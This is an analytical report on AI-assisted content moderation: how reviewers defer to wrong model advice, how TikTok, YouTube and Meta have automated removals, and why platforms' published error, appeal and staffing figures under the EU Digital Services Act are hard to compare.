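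### What wrong advice does

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), tested whether a language model can help people report illegal posts under the EU's Digital Services Act. The 450 participants were ordinary users in Germany, not professional moderators. Each saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the section of German law that each illegal post broke.

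A third of the participants worked without advice. Another third saw one suggested section with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several sections, with none selected in advance. The advice was correct for one of the two illegal posts and deliberately wrong for the other. For the post with wrong advice, the arguments favoured the same incorrect section that the other group saw as a suggestion.

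| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the advice was correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was correct | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points among users of the single suggestion, but by only 8 among users of the arguments. The single suggestion's small advantage when the advice was correct may be due to chance. If it is real, users get more answers right with the single suggestion when the model is wrong less than about 14% of the time, and with the arguments when it is wrong more often. This is a reason to use arguments for escalated cases, where models are wrong much more often than on ordinary posts.

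The posts covered two easy kinds of case (banned symbols and illegal drug sales) and two hard ones (incitement to crime and incitement to hatred). Sekwenz and colleagues don't give separate accuracy figures for easy and hard cases. When the advice was wrong, results did not differ significantly among the four kinds, so the experiment doesn't show that people resist bad advice better in easy cases.

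People were most likely to accept an incorrect suggestion when it named a closely related section, such as incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. They more often rejected suggestions that had nothing to do with the post, and the arguments offered less extra protection in those cases. Reviewers may similarly be more likely to miss a model's plausible errors than its absurd ones.

The paper doesn't report accuracy for the group without advice, so it is unclear whether either assistant made people more accurate. Users wrote no better explanations for their reports with an assistant than without one.

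Jain and colleagues compared ratings made with and without a model's advice. On sentences where the model had low confidence, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the model was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. When raters saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the model was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

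### When the mix of cases changes

A filter also changes the share of violations that reviewers get used to seeing. In Google's first pilot, about 10% of the queue broke the rules. The filter would have left 585 of every 1,000 reports, and about 95 of those, or 16%, would have been violations. The share could be far higher among posts that a good model has escalated as likely violations.

Suppose an ambiguous phrase is four times as common in violations as in allowed posts. In a queue where 10% of posts are violations, a post with the phrase has a 31% chance of being a violation. In a queue where half are violations, the chance is 80%. A reviewer who has learned to expect violations may therefore remove a post that a colleague working in a queue with fewer violations would leave up. This can be sensible within one queue, but a reviewer who kept the habit after moving to appeals or to a sample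 of ordinary posts would wrongly remove some of them.

None of the moderation experiments here varied the share of violations, so the closest evidence on its effect comes from searches of images for rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they need more evidence before they report a threat. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

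*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. Deciding whether a joke is hateful also differs from finding a knife in an X-ray, since reviewers may see every word and still disagree about the meaning.

If the effect carries over, reviewers of escalated posts and quality auditors would make opposite mistakes. Reviewers of escalated posts see many violations and may become too ready to remove posts. Auditors check posts that the model passed, of which perhaps one in 1,000 is a violation, and may stop noticing violations. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets in laboratory tests. An auditor who missed 40% would find three of every five violations.

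Repetition can also make moderators more likely to judge a headline true. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, studied 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, who worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines.

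The difference is only about three percentage points after a single earlier exposure, but moderators may see the same false claim many times. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, the effect disappeared for false headlines when moderators judged accuracy at the first viewing. A reviewer who only checks whether a post matches a banned topic may not think about its accuracy. Asking reviewers whether a claim is true could therefore protect them when they review misinformation, though it would do little for those enforcing policies on insults or nudity.

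### Hiding the verdict or showing only evidence

The simplest way to keep reviewers from deferring to the model is to hide its answer until they have made their own decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. Schroeder and colleagues' finding that suggestions changed crowdworkers' labels also supports this approach. But none of the experiments here tested it with professional moderators. A reviewer could also still change a correct decision after seeing the model's wrong one.

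The fourth of Google's arrangements avoids this problem, as long as the reviewer never sees the model's answer. If the two answers differ, the item gets another review, and the original reviewer isn't asked to reconsider. In an offline test, the model's labels differed from the reviewers' on 7.4% of 80,000 decisions. Google's researchers examined 400 of these disagreements and agreed with the model's label in 34% to 49% of them, depending on the policy. They weren't policy experts, but the result suggests that many disagreements reveal human mistakes. The method can't find mistakes that the model and the reviewer both make.

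Another option is to show reviewers evidence without a verdict. In the fact-checking study, raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations judged 73.3% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. They improved when the model was right (from 71.3% to 79.3%) and did no worse when it was wrong. When a majority vote of these raters decided the low-confidence sentences, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy, two percentage points more than with unaided raters.

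Practice may explain some of those two points, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and many of the later raters had probably done the task before. In a further round with more experienced raters, the system reached 90.3% without assistance. Showing these raters only the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A platform therefore can't test a display once on new reviewers and assume it will keep working.

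Showing opposing arguments limited the damage from wrong advice in the reporting experiment. Fact-checkers who saw one full case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" also avoided being misled, but they gained nothing when the model was right. For moderation, evidence might mean earlier messages in a thread, a translation or a similar past case. Even this can mislead reviewers if the model selects only material that supports its own conclusion.

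### Mixing in routine and known cases

Adding ordinary posts to an escalated queue would bring its mix closer to normal traffic. If half of the escalated posts are violations, adding one clearly allowed post for every four escalated ones lowers the share of violations to 40%. But the added posts take up a fifth of the reviews, and reviewers may recognise them as filler. Rotating reviewers between escalated posts and random samples that the platform already needs for audits might require less extra reviewing.

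Known cases could also help if reviewers learn the correct answer straight afterwards, rather than the cases being used only to check their accuracy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Slowing people down and having them work in pairs both failed. The one method that worked was to insert short bursts with many targets and give feedback, but this also caused more false alarms.

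Such bursts might suit auditors who rarely see a violation. Reviewers of escalated posts would instead need a run of allowed posts with feedback, which might reduce false removals but increase missed violations. The evidence for inserted cases is also mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not help people detect more targets than a second screening did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as difficult to mitigate. A platform would need to compare false removals and missed violations before and after it changed the mix of posts.

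### From crowdworkers to professional moderators

Experience seems to reduce deference to AI but not eliminate it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in education, practising tutors and crowdworkers saw labels from an AI. When the label was wrong, 66.0% of the tutors' answers were also wrong, compared with 75.5% of the crowdworkers'. Some of those answers would have been wrong without the AI, but participants who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer such mistakes.

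The best direct evidence on professional moderators is more reassuring. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 English posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words marked and labelled, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. One in ten posts complied with the policy, and another one in ten broke it but came with a wrong explanation.

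The marked words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time of about 18 seconds. The general rule saved no time, and most moderators consulted it only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on allowed posts or posts with wrong explanations. By contrast, Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds.

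However, people had written or corrected the explanations in the Snapchat test, and most of the explanations were right. Moderators who see mostly good advice for months may start to check it less carefully. The posts also came from a public hate speech dataset instead of a queue of escalated cases, where the model's suggestions would be wrong more often and moderators would be less sure of their own views.

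Time pressure is another reason for caution. The Snapchat moderators knew that the researchers were timing them, but none of these experiments set the kind of target that many professional reviewers have to meet. Accepting a suggestion is usually the quickest way to finish a case, so a strict target could make even experts defer more often. It could also make some remedies too slow to use. In the reporting experiment, the arguments added 32 seconds to the median decision, which is more than the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole post.

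A platform can test how often its own reviewers adopt a model's mistakes in normal working conditions. It could take reference cases that the model gets wrong, show the model's answer to only a random half of the reviewers, and keep the usual time targets. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would give that rate.

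## Published figures: removals, appeals and the 2020 reviewer shortage

The closest evidence of what happens when a whole platform suddenly has too few reviewers comes from spring 2020, since none of the experiments with reviewers tested this. The COVID-19 pandemic created a natural experiment, in which outside events, rather than a researcher, changed the conditions.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

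YouTube's software normally flagged potentially harmful videos and sent them to people for a decision. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes two options YouTube had when most reviewers had to stay at home. The company could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations up, or it could let the software remove many videos without review, knowing that some broke no rules. YouTube chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, where removals more than tripled.

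| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | over 11 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | about 0.7% | about 1.4% |

The removal totals come from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*, the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and the figure of 161,000 reinstated videos from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

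Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. This suggests that a larger share of the removals was wrong, but it doesn't show how many were. At least 161,000 removals were mistakes if appeal reviewers were right, and more than five million were if the appealed videos were typical of all removed videos. The true number is probably between the two, but that range is too wide to be much use.

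Many mistakes may well have gone unchallenged. YouTube mostly did not issue strikes for videos it removed without human review, so uploaders had less reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so nobody but the uploader was likely to miss them. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the software had removed one million such videos, the wrongly removed videos would be about six times the number reinstated.

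YouTube later brought some reviewers back and planned to send them to the areas where they would have the most impact. According to YouGov, the Financial Times reported that the software had been "over-zealous", and Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said computers lacked the human ability to understand cultural context.

This episode tested the classifiers of 2020, not current vision-language models. YouTube lowered its standard for removal when it lost reviewers, so the figures mix the effects of both changes. The old standard would have produced fewer false removals and more missed violations. The figures show part of the damage from over-removal, but not how much harm it prevented.

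### TikTok's rising automated share

TikTok's figures cover a more gradual change. Software made 49% of the removals under TikTok's Community Guidelines in the European Union in the last quarter of 2023, according to a report by the company. It made 80% of video removals in the first half of 2024, according to Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024).

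The global share has also risen. It was about 87% in the second quarter of 2025, based on figures in The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, and 97.4% a year later, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The table includes the quarters in between.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Automated share | Other removals | Reinstated, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
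| Q2 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 25 million | 3.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 205 million | 91% | 18 million | 4.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 175 million | 87% | 23 million | 4.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 184 million | 97% | 6 million | 4.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 188 million | 97% | 5 million | 3.3% |

The third-quarter figures come from Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, and those for the next two quarters from IT-Online.

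Most of the increase happened in a single quarter. Between late 2025 and early 2026, removals outside the automated count fell by almost 75%, while total removals rose by 5%. TikTok may have changed how it moderates videos, or it may have changed what it counts as automated. IT-Online describes the early 2026 figure as videos "detected and taken down" by automated technology, whereas allAfrica says that automated systems "detected" 97.4% of violations in the following quarter. A video that software finds and a person then removes would fit the second description but might not fit the first.

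According to TikTok's California filing, a separate company took over the US platform on January 22, 2026, which may have caused another break in the series. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this company now publishes its own enforcement data. If the global totals no longer include US videos, the figures from before and after the takeover aren't strictly comparable.

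TikTok's EU removal total included comments for the first time in the second half of 2025, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports. The total was 112 million, compared with 27.8 million in the previous half-year, and 93.8% of removals were automated. Suppose that 28 million of the removals were videos and other previously counted content, still 80% automated, and 84 million were comments, 98% automated. The overall automated share would then be about 94% without any change in how TikTok handled videos.

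The share of removals made by software also varies widely between policies. In late 2023, software made 68% of the EU removals under TikTok's mental and behavioural health rules but only 0.6% of those under its youth safety rules. By April 2026, TikTok listed youth safety among the clear-cut areas where it removes videos automatically. Software also made only 33% of ad removals and 19% of account bans in late 2023.

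Automation has spared reviewers some distressing work. TikTok says the number of videos its moderators removed for shocking and graphic content fell by 60% over 2024, as software handled more of them.

### How the share can rise while errors double

In this hypothetical example, 10,000 posts break a platform's policy. The platform then cuts its reviewers and lets the software remove more posts.

| | Before | After |
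|---|---|---|
| Removed by software | 8,000 | 9,700 |
| Removed by reviewers | 2,000 | 300 |
| Automated share of removals | 80% | 97% |
| False removals | 500 | 1,000 |
| Missed violations | 500 | 1,000 |

The platform removes 10,000 posts both before and after the change. Before the change, 9,500 of those removals are correct, so 5% are wrong, and the platform misses 5% of violations. Afterwards, both rates are 10%. A report that gave only total removals and the automated share would make the change look like an improvement.

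The share also leaves out every post that reviewers decide to keep up. If they check 50,000 flagged posts and remove 300, only those 300 count. On a platform that removes obvious violations automatically and escalates uncertain cases, most of the reviewers' work may be clearing posts. A platform with an automated share of 97% could therefore have people deciding nearly all the hard cases, in any of the three senses, or hardly any of them.

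### Error rates and their definitions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish indicators of accuracy. One company has changed its definition, which is relevant when comparing the results.

TikTok's first EU report, in September 2023, calculated accuracy from videos and ads that users had appealed. For the last quarter of that year, TikTok instead counted a decision as an error if the company had later overturned it. It also began including restrictions, such as limits on who can see a video, as well as removals. This gave an error rate of 1.4%. Under that definition, a wrongful removal that nobody challenges may count as accurate.

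TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct". The apparent error rate tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. But TikTok had begun counting comments, and data collection under a common EU reporting template had started on July 1, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. Because of these changes, it is impossible to tell from the figures whether the software got worse.

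The new template has fields for accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results, which cover the second half of 2025.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
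| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

TikTok's recall of 93.8% may not mean that its software catches far more violations than Facebook's, because the figure equals TikTok's automated share of enforcement. If TikTok used that share as its recall, violations count as missed by the software only if the company found them some other way. Violations that nobody found are left out. In the hypothetical example above, recall defined this way would rise from 80% to 97%, while the share of all violations that the platform caught fell from 95% to 90%.

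TikTok's other figures support this reading. For every correct removal, a precision of *P* implies 1/*P* − 1 false removals, and a recall of *R* implies 1/*R* − 1 missed violations. Accuracy also counts allowed posts that the software correctly left alone. If there are none of these in the data, accuracy is at its minimum:

1 / (1/*P* + 1/*R* − 1)

TikTok reported 91.8%, just above the minimum of 91.7%. The data must therefore have contained very few allowed posts that the software left alone, even though such posts make up almost all of TikTok's traffic.

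Facebook's figures look very different. Its accuracy can round to 100% with a recall of only 52% if violations are rare in the data, as they are in ordinary traffic. Facebook may therefore have seriously tried to count the violations its software missed. If so, its low recall is more informative than TikTok's high one. Its precision of 96% also differs from the roughly 91% that Meta gives for enforcement on Facebook in its own report for the first half of 2026, so even one company's precision figures can't be compared without checking what they cover.

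Snapchat reported 84% accuracy, but its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89.6%, so the three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. YouTube's results for users' content are close to those of a system that never flags anything. Its recall was 0.15% for users' content and almost 100% for ads, a difference that probably comes more from what YouTube counted than from what its software can detect.

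The law also requires these indicators for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, so readers can't tell from a figure for Belgium whether software works equally well in Dutch and French.

### Reviewers by language

TikTok had 6,287 moderators for the EU at the end of 2023. Of these, 2,334 worked in English, 837 in German and 650 in French, but only ten in Latvian, nine in Lithuanian and seven in Estonian. None worked in Irish or Maltese. Some people are counted under more than one language, and another 413 reviewed photos and profiles without being assigned to a language.

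The published error rates do not consistently fall as the number of reviewers rises. TikTok gave an error rate of 0.7% for Estonia, which had seven reviewers, and 2.4% for Germany, which had 837. The lower rate doesn't mean that Estonia's reviewers did a better job, because TikTok counted only overturned decisions as errors. A country may look more accurate if few people appeal or few reviewers can recognise a mistake.

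The total has since fallen by 41%, from 6,354 moderators in October 2024 to 3,738 in the report for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, although the latest figure is 64 higher than six months earlier. Over the same period, the number of EU users rose from just over 150 million to 189 million. There was one moderator for about every 24,000 users in 2024 and one for about every 51,000 in 2026.

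Cutting the number of human reviewers can raise the automated share of removals even if the software doesn't improve. If software makes 80 removals for every 20 that people make, and human removals then fall by 41%, the automated share rises from 80% to 87%.

Staffing figures are as hard to compare between companies as error rates. Meta reported that all its moderators are proficient in English but only 4% work exclusively in it. The same moderators serve Facebook and Instagram, and some of those who work in Spanish or Portuguese also handle content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without giving a language for them or explaining what they do. X's count of moderators proficient in English was higher than its total count of moderators. The figures don't include how many hours people spend on each language or how many posts are waiting.

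### The EU's database of decisions

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to send a record of each restriction to a public database. One such record, TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), states that TikTok removed some content for harassment and bullying after a report. It cites the rule and explains it in general terms. The records don't include the post or a link to it, so outsiders can't check whether a decision was right.

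The database is still useful for studying how platforms act. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million records from eight large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU. Platforms that automated more also acted faster. Mutu and Pătraș (2026), in *TikTok, child safety, and the Digital Services Act*, used 11.6 million TikTok records from four points in 2024 and 2025 to study how the platform protects minors. But the records don't include the language of the content, so researchers can't use them to tell whether automation is more common in languages with few reviewers.

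The records also often contradict the platforms' own reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million records from the second half of 2025 with the reports for the same months. The table shows how many actions four platforms reported taking on their own initiative under their terms and conditions.

| | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
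| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Disagreements between the platforms' reports and their database records about automation are more serious for studying the division of work. TikTok marked about 91% of its database records as fully automated, roughly in line with its report. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no records as fully automated. Pinterest reported a very high share of solely automated actions, but almost all its records describe detection by people and a partly automated decision. X marked nearly every record as involving no automation, even though it had acted on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

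The ranking of platforms by how much they automate therefore depends on the source. Some of the disagreement may come from how companies define their categories. If software recommends a removal and a reviewer accepts it with one click, one company could call the decision partly automated and another could call it human.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, so it depends on who appeals. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 removals and 5,000 of them are wrong. Users appeal 20% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, and the appeal reviewers make no mistakes. There are 1,950 appeals, of which 1,000 succeed. The overturn rate is 51% and the platform reinstates 1% of everything it removed, while the actual error rate is 5%.

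If the platform then makes appealing easier and users appeal 5% of the correct removals, the overturn rate drops to 17%, even though the platform has made the same mistakes as before.

Companies tend to prefer reporting restorations as a share of all removals, because that figure is smaller than the share of appeals. In a statement defending its moderation, TikTok (2026) cited, as data on accuracy, that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in late 2025. If all the restored videos had been removed by mistake, that share is only a minimum for the error rate. The two measures were far apart in TikTok's EU report for late 2023. Its stated error rate for automated decisions was 1.4%, but uploaders and advertisers made 1,588,819 appeals that quarter and TikTok reversed 945,095 actions, equal to 59% of the appeals. TikTok warns against comparing appeals and reversals directly,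 since some cases carry over from one quarter to the next.

Across all platforms, users have appealed 165 million decisions under the Digital Services Act and won 30% of the time, for almost 50 million reversals in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% rate is weak evidence of how accurate the decisions that nobody appealed were.

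Cases that reach an outside dispute body are even less typical, because the user has usually already lost an appeal to the platform. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that these bodies closed 59 disputes involving TikTok in the second half of 2024. They disagreed with TikTok in 17, agreed in 13 and closed the other 29 without a formal decision. The overturn rate is 57% if only formal decisions are counted, or 29% if all closed cases are.

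Users can also appeal a platform's decision to leave a post up, and these appeals are where missed violations appear. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, Euronews (2026) reports. It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The rate was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*.

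TikTok's own reviewers had changed such decisions much less often. In late 2023, people who had reported content made 221,090 appeals, and TikTok removed 12,976 items as a result, or about 6%. The gap between 6% and 83% doesn't measure how often TikTok is wrong, because the 6% covers every kind of report and an earlier period, while the 83% covers only hate speech disputes that somebody took to an outside body. Competent people also often disagree about hate speech, so some of the gap may come from who made the second decision. If a platform's appeal reviewers read the policy the same way as the first reviewer, they will overturn few decisions, even if outsiders would read it differently.

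## Case reports from Meta and TikTok

Company announcements, leaks to journalists, and disputes with users and staff provide some details about Meta and TikTok that published totals leave out, such as how a user lost an appeal or which jobs the company cut.

### Meta's plan, from early tests to deployment

Meta's recent changes began because it was removing too much content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta says it then halved its mistakes in the United States within a few months. It turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. These steps didn't depend on language models, so the models can't account for all the later improvements in accuracy.

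In the same report, from May 2025, Meta said language models were beginning to do better than people in "select policy areas", but it didn't name the areas or give any scores. Meta was already using the models to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rules. This was a cautious way to start, because a mistake could leave a violation up but couldn't remove an allowed post.

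By the end of the year, a newer generation of models had beaten both Meta's automated systems and its reviewers in one test at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a move to these models "over the next few years", while people concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult areas.

In its March 2026 announcement, Meta (2026) gave more early results.

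| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Impersonation of celebrities | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated people |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations caught as by review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Ads with scams or other serious violations | 7% fewer views |

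Only the result for sexual solicitation compares both the system's correct removals and its mistakes with those of reviewers. For example, if reviewers had made 90 correct removals and 10 wrong ones, the system would have made about 180 correct removals and seven or eight wrong ones. The first two results don't show how many legitimate messages or parody accounts the systems wrongly blocked. The smallest effect, the 7% fall in views of bad ads, came after broader testing. None of the four tasks is about satire or hate speech, where competent people often disagree.

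Meta also said it would compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploy the system only if it consistently did better than current methods. The systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would keep the decisions described earlier, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta planned to strengthen its own team of specialists while using fewer outside vendors, and promised to publish its successes and challenges along the way.

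### Half of human review requests

On June 25, 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, for both posts and ads, according to four people familiar with the plan. For some types of content, Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% by the end of the year.

Summaries of the report disagree about when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, and 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives 2026. The later date is much more likely, because Meta said in December 2025 that it was testing the newer models and in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy them. Some of the replacement may have started earlier, since language models were clearing posts from queues by May 2025.

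The half refers to cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, which are a small part of all moderation. If people had been deciding 10% of cases, replacing half of those reviews would raise the automated share from 90% to 95%. The figure also doesn't show how difficult the replaced cases were. In Google's 2024 pilot, a much older model could have removed about 41% of user reports from the queue while missing few violations, so Meta could have replaced many reviews without giving its models any hard cases.

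In the Financial Times report on Meta's plan for the rest of the year, the 90% figure applied only to certain types of content. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by the internet rights campaign group APC, exaggerates the plan by describing it as replacing 90% of Meta's content moderation.

The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year and thought Meta was mainly trying to help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality. Both motives could be real, since a model can be both cheaper and more accurate than a reviewer. They would lead to different decisions only if a model were cheaper but no better, in which case Meta's own condition for deployment would require it to wait.

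According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), some Meta employees thought the company wasn't waiting long enough. They said the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of how well the models worked. Meta rejected the criticism.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main evidence is its claim that, on average, its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the models would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrong ones on the same material, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. That gain is useful, but the 13% drop in mistakes is much smaller than the 60% drop Meta had reported for sexual solicitation, which suggests that the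 March examples were among the models' best results.

The models can also do worse in some areas than their average shows. In this hypothetical test, reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language.

| | Cases | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages the models handle well | 8,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Other languages | 2,000 | 200 | 270 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

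The models make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more in the second group of languages. Someone working on those languages would see moderation get worse, even though Meta's average would be correct. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate their decisions are.

If Meta acts on 20% more posts and the models make 13% fewer mistakes per action, the total number of wrong actions still goes up by about 4%.

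It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta gave the same two numbers to the Financial Times in June, the New York Times in July and the Guardian in November. In November, it attributed them to its "latest tests". But around June, it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. The new model might have produced the same averages, or Meta might have been repeating the results of an earlier test.

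### Banned users who couldn't reach a person

The New York Times described people who had lost their accounts, including Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the appeal as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

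In another case, hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. A reviewer who saw only the offending posts might have made the same decision as the software, because the relevant evidence was in the account's history. Meta's March announcement describes a system that can use such evidence, and that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile.

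A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence that language models make worse decisions than people. But Roberts didn't explain why the appeals failed, which the users had also complained about. Meta had said that people would make the final decision on such appeals. An automated rejection with no further review would contradict that.

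The cases also can't show how common wrongful bans are, because journalists look for people with a clear grievance and someone can sign a petition without having lost an account. They do show how much harm one mistake can do. For a family whose income depends on an account, losing it for a week may matter more than dozens of wrongly removed comments, but an error rate that counts each decision once gives every mistake the same weight.

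Automated customer support can also lead to wrongful bans. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering, reports that anyone could take over an account by asking the bot to change its email address. Hackers can then post material that gets the owner banned, as happened to Rodney. This can happen even if the moderation system judges each post correctly.

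### What Meta's staff describe

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published a broader account of the change from employees. According to Harrison Dupré's (2026) summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they described greatly reduced teams and AI systems that missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They said posts were wrongly removed and users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said even people with contacts at Meta struggled to find anyone who could help with a highly nuanced case.

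In reply, Meta repeated its test figures and said users could appeal. It also called claims that enforcement depended on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless".

Some of the staff's account fits what Meta has announced. In spring 2026, the company cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to different roles, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC says the cuts included people who worked on platform integrity. In August, Reuters reported on a January plan called Project Organization Transformation, under which AI would take over much of Meta's daily work and many teams could shrink by 60%. Hours before the first round of cuts began in May, Meta cancelled a second round planned for November.

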